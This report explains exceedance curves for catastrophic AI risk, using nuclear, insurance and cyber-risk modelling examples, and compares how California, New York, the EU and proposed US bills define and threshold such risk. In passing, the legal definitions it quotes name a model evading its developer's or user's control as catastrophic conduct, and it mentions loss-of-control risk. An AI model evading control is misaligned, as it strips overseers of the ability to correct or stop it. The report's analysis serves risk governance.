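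## What does an exceedance curve add, and can its readers use it?

The probability of a catastrophe depends on how bad an event has to be to count as one. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for instance, thought a small AI disaster by 2050 was 31 times as likely as one that kills a tenth of humanity. An exceedance curve shows the probability of exceeding each size of loss on one graph, so a board can see the whole range before it decides which losses matter most.

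### Building the curve

The height of an exceedance curve at a loss of size x is F(x), the sum of the yearly frequencies of all events that would cause at least that much loss. In the four-event example, all four events kill at least 10 people. If we treat their yearly probabilities as frequencies, F(10) is 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.00001, or 0.11101.

| At least this many deaths | Events that count | Yearly frequency, F(x) | Return period |
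|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A, B, C, D | 0.11101 | 9 years |
| 1,000 | B, C, D | 0.01101 | 91 years |
| 100,000 | C, D | 0.00101 | 990 years |
| 100 million | D | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |

The return period is 1 divided by the frequency, or the average gap between losses of at least that size. A loss with a 100-year return period has about a 63% chance of happening at least once in a given century and could happen twice in a decade, but readers can easily mistake the return period for a schedule.

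The curve is flat between the sizes in the table. For example, F(50 million) is 0.00001, the same as F(100 million), because D is the only event that kills at least 50 million people.

The area under the curve is the expected loss. Each event adds a strip as high as its frequency and as wide as its loss, so D's strip is 0.00001 high and 100 million wide, with an area of 1,000. Someone who has only the curve can recover the total by adding up the flat stretches:

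(10 × 0.11101) + (990 × 0.01101) + (99,000 × 0.00101) + (99,900,000 × 0.00001) ≈ 1,111 deaths a year

The last stretch, which only D reaches, supplies 999 of the 1,111.

C and D shared a cell on the UK-style risk matrix, but they are far apart on the curve. If analysts split event B into ten variants, the curve stays the same because F(1,000) adds the variants back together. According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter for engineering students, a matrix generally leaves out the combined effect of several possible events.

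### From reactors to reinsurance

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) is the best-known early use of these curves. It estimated the risk from the 100 nuclear plants the US expected to have by about 1980. The country had only about 200 reactor-years of commercial experience, and no fuel had melted, so there were no serious accidents to count. The team, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, instead used fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures in parts such as pumps, valves and power supplies could combine into an accident.

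The study's summary plotted reactor accidents on the same graph as dam failures, fires, air crashes and other accidents. For any number of deaths, readers could compare the heights of the lines to see which kind of accident was more likely to kill at least that many people. The study concluded that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to kill large numbers of people.

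The notes included two important qualifications that could not be seen in the lines. The nuclear probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction and the consequences by a factor of four. A shaded band around the nuclear line would have shown this uncertainty. The curves also counted only deaths soon after an accident, leaving out later deaths from cancer.

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how critics attacked the study's comparisons with other risks, its incomplete data, its calculations and its limited peer review. In 1979 the commission partly rejected the study, but it later recovered its reputation because it had identified weaknesses that led to the accident at Three Mile Island that year. The study's analysis of how accidents happen was thus stronger than the comparison that made its curves so persuasive.

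Insurers use exceedance curves to judge how unusual a loss is. In 2011, natural disasters cost insurers $110 billion worldwide, the second-highest total since the reinsurer Swiss Re began publishing figures in 1970. AIR Worldwide's *Taking A Comprehensive View of Catastrophe Risk Worldwide* puts that total near a 15-year return period on the firm's own curve, which means a total at least that high has about a 6.7% chance of occurring in any year. On that curve, a director should expect a few such years over a career, even though 2011 might look like a freak year from the historical record alone.

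Insurers draw two main versions of the exceedance curve, one for the largest single event in a year and one for the year's total. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2017) illustrates the difference with four simulated years. The third year has two events, with losses of 500 and 300, and no other year has a loss above 100. The chance of a loss above 600 is zero on the first curve and one in four on the second, because the third year's losses total 800.

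F(x) counts events, so it differs from the curve for the largest event when events are common. For rare losses, the two nearly match. *Catastrophe Modeling*, the manual for the actuarial program Aggregate, explains that only a frequency makes sense for losses that recur more than once a year.

*Do Actuaries Dream of Cyber Cats*, a paper from the insurance broker Gallagher, says actuaries use the single-event curve to price reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, and the yearly-total curve to work out how much capital a company must hold. The paper adds that the market has not settled what counts as one event in a cyber attack. AI has the same problem. If a faulty model update costs 1,000 companies $1 million each, an analyst could record one event of $1 billion or 1,000 events of $1 million. Recording one event raises the far end of the single-event curve, while recording 1,000 leaves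 it at zero, though the yearly total is the same. A board should therefore also ask for the yearly total, or at least for the definition of an event.

### Limit lines

A regulator can draw a second line on the graph and require the curve to stay below it. Wellock recounts that in 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed a limit that related the probability of a reactor accident to the amount of radioactive iodine it would release. Farmer thought the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he bent the line to make the limit stricter for large accidents.

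When the loss is a number of deaths, N, engineers call the graph an FN curve. The usual limit has this form:

F(N) ≤ C / N^α

C sets the height of the line and α its steepness. If α is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, which TU Delft calls risk neutral. If α is 2, it must be a hundred times rarer. The Dutch line for hazardous industrial sites has C = 0.001 and α = 2. It allows a site one accident with 10 or more deaths per 100,000 years, and one with 100 or more deaths per 10 million years.

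The simplest limit is F = 1/N. The four-event example exceeds it at all four events, by a factor of 1.1 at 10 deaths, 11 at 1,000 deaths, 101 at 100,000 deaths and 1,000 at 100 million deaths. A director can see from the widening gap that the breach is largest at event D.

But a limit line can also reject the safer of two systems. Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that such lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Here are two invented systems under the limit F = 1/N. System 1 has one possible accident, which kills 10,000 people. System 2 has four possible accidents, and its curve is at 90% of the limit at each one's death toll.

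| At least this many deaths | Limit | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.00011 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00011 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00011 | 0.0009 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 0.00009 |
| Expected deaths per year | | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Verdict | | Fails | Passes |

System 2 passes the test even though it kills three times as many people on average as System 1. System 1 fails because its curve is 10% too high at one point, and how far the curve is below the line everywhere else doesn't affect the result.

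The verdict holds only if 10,000 deaths at once are much worse than 10,000 separate deaths. If the harm of an accident with N deaths grows with N^1.5, System 2 still does more harm on average. If it grows with N², System 1 does more, by about a tenth. The verdict therefore depends on a strong aversion to large accidents, which a "risk neutral" line is not supposed to include.

The charge of inconsistency concerns what happens when a regulator judges two systems together. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example. One system has an accident that kills 10 people every ten years, and the other has one that kills 100 people every hundred years. Each exactly reaches the limit of 1/N a year, so together they should exactly reach a limit of 2/N. But the combined frequency is 0.11 a year for accidents with 10 or more deaths, where the limit is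 0.2, and 0.01 a year for those with 100 or more, where the limit is 0.02. The combined curve therefore reaches at most 55% of the limit.

If both accidents were 50% more frequent, each system would fail when assessed alone, but the pair would pass when assessed together, at about 83% of the joint limit. An AI company with several models could get the same advantage by asking a regulator to assess them as one system.

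Evans and Verlander would instead minimise average harm, giving extra weight to large accidents if society wants that. This avoids both problems, but someone has to state the weight. A limit line can still be useful as a prompt for closer study. Dutch authorities treat theirs as a reference and have to justify accepting a site whether it is above or below the line.

### How analysts could draw a curve for AI

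There is no list of past AI disasters to sort by size, so analysts have to build the distribution of losses from scenarios. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide this work into two stages. Analysts first write scenarios that trace each step from a source of danger to a harm, then estimate how likely and how severe each scenario is.

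Where data can't supply a number, experts estimate it. Analysts can combine these estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join the variables and each variable's probability depends on the variables whose arrows point to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes such networks for AI-enabled hacking and works through the example of phishing, in which attackers trick people with fake messages.

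The arrows matter because steps in an attack tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose an attack has two steps. One attacker in ten is an expert who succeeds at each step 80% of the time, and the rest are novices who succeed 5% of the time. The average success rate per step is 12.5%. Squaring that gives 1.6% for the whole attack, but the true figure is 6.6%, because most attackers who get through the first step are experts. An analyst who treated the steps as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about four.

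*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the whole procedure to nine kinds of cyber attack, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. The damage in each scenario depends on the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm if it does. The researchers broke the attempts into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics.

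The researchers first estimated each factor for a world with little or no use of AI, drawing on case studies and reports on real attackers, and had a specialist review every scenario. They then chose two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators of what AI can do. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI able to solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. The experts gave ranges, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. To produce more estimates, the researchers used language models to simulate the experts, and a human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

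The last step was a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from an expert's range, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. Pooling the draws for all the experts gives a spread of possible damage estimates instead of a single one.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of 2025 raised the estimated damage above what it would be without AI. The estimates were significantly higher still for an AI that could reliably solve every benchmark task. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios.

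The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about chances of success. Their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The estimates were therefore least reliable for the most capable AI and for the damage figures that determine the far end of an exceedance curve. The language models gave lower estimates of total risk than the humans did, with narrower ranges. A company that replaced its experts with language models would get a more confident answer without any more evidence. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet, and published them partly so that other experts could identify where they disagree.

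The spread from this simulation shows how unsure the experts are about the average damage per year, whereas an exceedance curve shows how often losses of each size happen. Analysts could produce the curve from similar inputs by simulating individual years, with a random number of successful attacks in each year and a random loss for each attack.

An exceedance curve would be worth the effort because two changes with the same effect on the average can have different effects on the tail. In an invented example, one attack succeeds each year. Ninety per cent of successful attacks cost $1 million, 9% cost $10 million and 1% cost $100 million.

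| Loss per attack of at least | Yearly frequency without AI | If AI makes attacks ten times as common | If AI makes each attack ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| $10 million | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| $100 million | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $1 billion | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Expected loss per year | $2.8 million | $28 million | $28 million |

The last two columns have the same expected loss, $28 million, but only the last includes an attack that costs $1 billion. A board that saw just the expected loss couldn't tell whether it was facing more crime of a familiar kind or something new.

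### Pieces of a curve

No company, insurer or research group appears to have published a full exceedance curve for harm from AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best available method. One obstacle is that nobody can list in advance most of the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail.

Some published work supplies part of an exceedance curve. OpenAI's framework, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That definition gives a point on the curve's horizontal axis, but the framework doesn't give the probability needed for the vertical axis. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company no credit for a quantitative risk tolerance because that probability is missing.

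The survey of 272 experts that found 18 of 24 AI risks at 10% or more by 2030 comes closer. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts spread their probability for each risk over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, across ten areas of harm such as physical injury, financial loss and privacy. Adding the probabilities from the top level down gives the chance of harm at each level or worse, which is an exceedance curve with five points. If an expert gave 10% to level 5 and 15% to level 4, the chance of level 4 or worse would be 25%.

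The experts did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards and once assuming they add cost-effective ones. The second set of forecasts was lower, but the experts still gave every risk a more than 5% chance of catastrophe. Five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. A legislator can compare the two sets to see how much the experts expected cost-effective safeguards to help.

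For tail risk, though, the scale's top level is too broad. It starts at about a million deaths, so it includes both a disaster that kills two million people and the extinction of humanity. An expert who thought the first fairly likely and the second almost impossible could not have shown that on the scale.

### Copying the terrorism data call

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter wants the US government to collect estimates of losses from AI disasters, as it already does for terrorism. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes the precedent, an annual "data call" to insurers under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Congress passed the act in 2002, after insurers had come to see terrorism as nearly uninsurable. It requires some insurers to offer terrorism cover, and the government pays most of the losses above a certain level.

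Each year, the Treasury invents a detailed attack scenario and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane and explode it over data centres in Virginia, while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. Insurers receive the coordinates of the crash, the kinds of buildings it hits and the time until the cloud service recovers. They estimate property damage, lost business and disability claims, and work out how much they and the government would each pay. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, estimated losses exceeded $240 billion.

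For AI, the government would write scenarios such as a financial meltdown or an infrastructure collapse. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. The essay argues that insurers have skills missing from war games, because they estimate losses for a living with their own money at stake. The scenarios would be useful even without the estimates, since people who think through a disaster in detail may notice a precaution they could take now.

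The terrorism data call collects losses but not likelihoods, so each scenario gives a position on the graph's horizontal axis but no height. At one new scenario a year, the graph would also fill in very slowly. The essay also argues that underwriting would calm excessive fears by playing down the least plausible disasters. A cost estimate alone can't do that, because a director who learns that an AI disaster would cost $240 billion, but nothing about its probability, has more reason to be alarmed than before.

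An earlier paper closes this gap. In the process that Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose, one group writes the scenarios and a separate group of underwriters gives each a likelihood as well as a loss. The paper models catastrophes with a compound Poisson process, in which events arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each brings a loss drawn at random from the same distribution. The exceedance curve follows directly:

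F(x) = λ × (share of events with a loss of at least x)

If there is an event every ten years on average, and 1% of events kill at least 100,000 people, F(100,000) is 0.001 a year.

The paper also sorts events into those that have happened, those people have imagined and those nobody has imagined yet. Because F(x) is a sum, every event missing from the list makes the curve too low. Writing scenarios would correct only part of this error.

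Insurers may not be the right people to judge the worst cases. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), private markets could just about absorb an AI catastrophe that costs a few tens of billions of dollars, and anything much larger is almost uninsurable. Insurers have a commercial reason to estimate losses up to that size, but much less reason to study event D, which they would never cover. Their answers would also leave out uninsured people's losses, because insurers estimate only what they and the government would pay.

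The programme's future was still unsettled as of 29 September 2026. Both chambers of Congress had passed seven-year extensions, but the two versions differed on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

### The far end of the curve

Even with good data on small losses, the far end of a curve depends on the shape that analysts assume. Suppose they know from experience how often losses the size of A and B happen, so they have F(10) = 0.11101 and F(1,000) = 0.01101. They could draw a power law through the two points, in which the frequency falls by the same factor each time the loss grows tenfold. This gives 100,000 or more deaths about every 900 years and 100 million or more about every 29,000 years. An exponential curve, in which the frequency falls by the same factor for each additional death, can pass through the same two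 points, but its frequency for 100,000 or more deaths has about a hundred zeros after the decimal point.

No record of small accidents could show which curve is right. The power law also has no natural upper limit, so analysts have to choose one. The expected loss is about 6,800 deaths a year if they stop the curve at 100 million deaths, and about 61,000 if they extend it to eight billion, roughly the whole of humanity. A reader who sees only the graph may not realise that analysts chose the limit, or that the choice can change the expected loss ninefold.

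Some formal models of AI catastrophe assume the shape of the tail. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) assumes that losses are zero or small until an AI system crosses a critical point, after which they can grow without limit. Such models are useful for studying what a heavy tail would imply, but they aren't evidence that the tail is heavy.

Nuclear engineers struggled to estimate the probability of rare failures even in machines they had designed. In a dispute that Wellock describes, General Electric estimated that a reactor had less than a one in 400 trillion chance of failing to shut down when needed. Regulatory staff thought the shutdown system failed about once in 1,000 attempts, partly because a single defect could disable all the backups at once. Experts in three countries gave estimates between one in 100 and one in 10,000. An exceedance curve would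 have looked equally precise whether it used the company's estimate or the regulators'.

Shared causes like that defect are likely to be common in AI, because so many organisations use the same few models. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a 2026 paper on insuring AI agents, points out that a faulty update hits all of a provider's customers together, so an insurer can't spread the risk by signing up more of them. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If their losses are independent, the yearly total averages $10 million and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding $30 million. If one fault causes all the losses, there is a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but the second curve extends to $1 billion, more than thirty times as far as the first.

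Dependence also limits what anyone can conclude from the MIT survey. With 18 risks that each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if the same underlying event lay behind them all. The answer is probably in between, because the survey's categories overlap. A cyber attack, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such links. Analysts can model them with Bayesian networks or with copulas, which are formulas for how strongly several uncertain quantities move together. Both methods require an estimate of how strong the links are, and for catastrophes there is little evidence to base one on.

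A presenter can at least make these assumptions visible by drawing two or three curves, either one with a thin tail and one with a heavy tail, or one for each camp of experts. If the curves agree up to 1,000 deaths and then diverge, a board can see both how likely large losses might be and how little anyone knows about them. A single curve would hide this lack of knowledge, and adding model uncertainty to it would move the curve without showing why.

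### Reading a logarithmic graph

An exceedance curve for tail risk is almost impossible to read on ordinary axes. On a graph of the four-event example one metre wide and one metre tall, event C would be a millimetre from the left edge, and the curve at D would be less than a tenth of a millimetre above the bottom. Analysts therefore use logarithmic axes, on which each equal step multiplies the value by ten.

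Many people misread graphs with logarithmic axes. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in the US, in which 56% correctly interpreted graphs with two logarithmic axes, compared with 93% for graphs with ordinary axes. Third- and fourth-year engineering students also had significant difficulties, particularly with negative exponents such as 10^−4, and so did members of the public in another study.

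Those participants were not reading exceedance curves, and insurers, who use them regularly, may do better. But ecologists also work with graphs, and a director who sees one exceedance curve a year probably won't read it more accurately than they did. The curve is also easy to misread because its height at each loss size shows the frequency of losses of at least that size. A reader could take F(50 million) to be the frequency of a disaster with exactly 50 million deaths, an event that isn't in the analysis.

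Logarithmic axes can also lead people to choose the wrong safeguard if they judge each one by how far it moves the curve. Suppose the graph is 10 centimetres tall and runs from one event a year down to one in 100,000 years, so that every factor of ten takes up 2 centimetres. Eliminating event A would lower the left end of the curve by 2 centimetres and prevent one expected death a year. Halving the chance of D would lower the right end by only 6 millimetres but prevent 500 expected deaths a year.

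Better labels should help a little. The researchers who surveyed the ecologists recommend printing the original values on the axes, and unevenly spaced tick marks have helped students notice that a scale is logarithmic. On a risk report, "1 in 100,000 years" would replace 10^−5. A presenter could also keep the graph to show the overall shape and print a table beside it. The table would give the frequency of losses at three or four sizes, before and after each safeguard, and the expected deaths each safeguard would prevent. For the two safeguards above, the last column would show 1 and 500.

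## How do laws and regulators ask for tail risk to be stated?

An analyst needs a size of harm and a frequency to put a risk on an exceedance curve. US state laws on frontier AI specify a size of harm but not a frequency, while the EU asks companies for both but accepts words instead of numbers. Nuclear and aviation regulators have used numerical limits for decades, drawing on evidence AI regulators don't yet have.

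### California's 50 people or $1 billion

California enacted its law on frontier AI, SB 53, in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

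- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if both the harm and the conduct are present, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as alternatives. Under that reading, any escape from control would be catastrophic even if nobody got hurt.

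In the four-event example, A kills 10 people and falls below the cutoff, while B, C and D all count as catastrophic. A company that reports only whether a risk is catastrophic under California's definition therefore puts B and D in the same category, though D's expected loss is 100 times B's. Under the single-incident rule, a $5 billion loss may not count if criminals use a model to steal $1 million from each of 5,000 firms and each theft is a separate incident.

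The definition also sets a baseline by excluding information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose models that includes today's chatbots). A company therefore can't excuse dangerous instructions from its model by saying that a competitor's model already gives them. For this kind of harm, at least, the law also keeps companies from justifying a gradual rise in risk by comparing each release only with the one before.

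### What is a "foreseeable and material" risk?

SB 53 defines ordinary terms such as "property" and "deploy", but not "foreseeable" or "material". It also specifies no probability or time period. One company could therefore decide that a 1% chance per year is material and 0.1% is not, while another could set its threshold a thousand times lower.

A single probability cutoff wouldn't work well. A 0.001% chance per year of an incident that kills 51 people is an expected loss of about one death every 2,000 years, which hardly anyone would call material. Event D has the same probability but an expected loss of 1,000 deaths a year, so any cutoff that excludes the first risk also excludes event D.

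US securities law offers a better reading of "material." In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether a possible event is material to investors depends on its probability weighed against its magnitude. If a court read SB 53 this way, D would be material and the 51-death incident probably would not. But a court could instead take "material" to mean a chance large enough to notice, which would leave most tail risk outside the law.

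The vagueness matters less than it would in a law that banned risky models, because SB 53 mainly determines what companies have to write down. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. The company chooses the thresholds and can report all these results without giving any probabilities.

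SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. But "very low" is hard to prove false when nobody has defined it. If a company wrote "below 0.1% a year" while its own analysts estimated 2%, the attorney general would have a much clearer case.

A company's reports may also use the word "catastrophic" differently from the law. Anthropic, for example, uses the plain meaning in its risk reports and deals with the legal definitions elsewhere. If a company counts only events on the scale of D as catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophe in the four-event example is 0.001% a year. Under California's cutoff, which also includes B and C, it is 1.1%. A director who reads the risk report and an official who reads the legal filing could therefore see two correct figures for the chance of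 a catastrophe, one 1,100 times the other. OpenAI uses another threshold, with "severe harm" starting at thousands of deaths or injuries.

### New York's version

The governor signed the final amendment to New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The version of New York's frontier AI law that the legislature passed in 2025 covered "critical harm", which started at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison describes that version's liability standard as narrower than California's, because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Taken literally, that would exclude nearly all tail risk, since an event with a 0.1% chance isn't probable. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the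 amendment replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk" and its cutoffs.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York adds an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services. In both states, the developer explains its own approach to setting thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Illinois has since become the third state with a frontier AI law, as American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports. A company that operates in all three states can at least use one definition of catastrophic risk for California and New York, but that definition does not include likelihood.

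### What the EU asks for

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risk", which covers large-scale effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike California, the EU sets no number of deaths or sum of money at which systemic risk begins.

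The details are in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it is a recognised way for companies to show they comply with the Act. Companies that sign must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must take several steps for each risk.

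1. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be quantitative, qualitative or a mixture. The Code's own examples run from a single word such as "moderate", through a matrix entry such as "unlikely" combined with "high", to a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros.

2. It defines risk tiers. These must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one tier has to lie beyond what the model has reached. The company may add estimates of risk or of the model's tendency to misbehave, but doesn't have to.

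3. It explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It also has to justify why using them this way keeps the risk acceptable.

4. It allows a safety margin for errors in the assessment, for improvements in the model's abilities afterwards, and for safeguards that might fail.

The company sends its conclusions to the EU's AI Office in a report on each model. It must also describe foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold, so a decision maker knows in advance what should reopen the decision. None of the state laws described above requires as much.

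The Code requires more precision about timing than about the probability of a catastrophe. A company has to estimate when it expects to build a model that reaches the next tier, and can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. But it can describe the chance that the model then causes a catastrophe as just "unlikely", which readers could take to mean anything from 5% to 35%.

The EU's Code requires a company to decide whether the risk is acceptable, but it does not require a numerical risk threshold. The company chooses the risk tiers and argues that the risk below them is acceptable, and the AI Office judges the argument. A company could comply with both the Code and California's law without telling anyone the probability of a catastrophe.

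### Oxford's proposal for tiers with numbers

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) outlines a possible standard for risk tiers that would put the likelihood of harm first. Each tier would correspond to an expected harm, stated as "X% chance of Y harm", and would come with safeguards the company must apply. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society for the memo while the EU Code was still a draft.

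The memo gives four example risks. An 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might both be unacceptable. These figures only show the format. To use them, a decision maker would also need a time period and a number for the harm, since "serious" could describe both B and D.

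Not every risk allows such an estimate, so the memo recommends that companies use numbers where they can, scenarios where the error bars are too wide, and capability tiers as a last resort. In a scenario-based scheme, the full disaster is the top tier and a partial occurrence of it is a lower one. The EU Code has nearly the opposite order, since it requires tiers to be defined by capabilities and makes risk estimates an optional addition.

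Caputo and colleagues think hacking is the best place to start. Security experts have long measured it, existing incident reporting systems would reveal many AI-assisted attacks, and small harms will probably come before large ones because weak systems fall before well-defended ones. They find the severity of a loss of control hard to estimate because the outcomes vary so much. The worst part of the tail would therefore tend to be described with scenarios instead of numbers. Scenario tiers work if a disaster arrives in stages, but an engineered pandemic may have no partial version to put in the lower tier.

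The memo also recommends safety buffers that grow with the possible error in the risk estimate and with the severity of the tier. For example, if the limit is a 0.1% chance per year of 100,000 deaths and a company's estimate could be ten times too low, the estimate would have to be 0.01% or less. If the estimate could be only two times too low, 0.05% would be enough, so the company has a reason to improve its evidence as well as its safeguards.

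The memo describes a "risk budget", under which a company could choose any mix of safeguards that brings the model into an acceptable tier. This encourages cheaper and better safeguards, but the regulator has to trust the company's estimate of how much each one helps. The regulator could instead require particular safeguards for each tier whatever they cost, which may be wiser while the science is immature. The memo gives protecting a model's weights from theft as an example of a safeguard that might be worth requiring in any case.

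The company would also reassess the models it had released when the threat environment changed, and might have to move them to a higher tier. Governments would have to supply some of the information, because they are better placed than AI companies to study terrorist groups.

Caputo and colleagues want governments and the public, rather than companies, to decide how much risk is acceptable. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups similarly asked the US Senate, in a September letter, for binding government-set safety standards with mandatory independent audits.

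### When could a US regulator step in?

The three federal proposals of late 2026 would go further than the state laws by letting the government block a model. The definition of danger would then matter much more, because an official would have to decide whether a particular model meets it.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues explain that, under the discussion draft that followed, models would also have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Neither description includes a number of deaths or a probability.

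The draft would, however, let CAISI, a federal AI centre, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. These limits could be numerical, but they would restrict the pace of progress rather than the risk. METR's attempts to measure that pace at Anthropic gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, which suggests that even these limits would be hard to enforce precisely.

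The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the first week of December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations for testing, whereas SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside the companies. Hashim and colleagues call FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards. They describe all three bills as giving the government power over "dangerous" models. How much risk the bills allow will depend on the final definitions and on who applies them.

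Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a more specific trigger. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

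The cutoffs resemble California's, but the word "imminent" changes their effect. Event D has the same 0.001% chance every year, so it may never be imminent, even though it accounts for 90% of the expected loss in the example. The same problem could arise with "immediate danger" in the SAFE AI outline, but it matters less there because the government could deal with slower or less certain dangers through its safety standards. A narrow trigger is reasonable for an emergency power that would let an official stop a company's main product at short notice, but that power shouldn't be the only one.

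Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has said it will revise the draft.

A bipartisan bill from July takes the opposite approach. It would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it deems capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. A system can be capable of causing a catastrophe that is extremely unlikely, so this wording could cover event D, along with many systems that nobody would want to shut down.

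| Text | Severity | Capability or conduct | Likelihood | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Help with weapons, unsupervised crime or cyberattack, or evading control | "Foreseeable and material" | Capability thresholds, and whether to give any probability |
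| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No cutoff | Measurable capability tiers | An estimate, in words or numbers | The tiers, and the case that the risk is acceptable |
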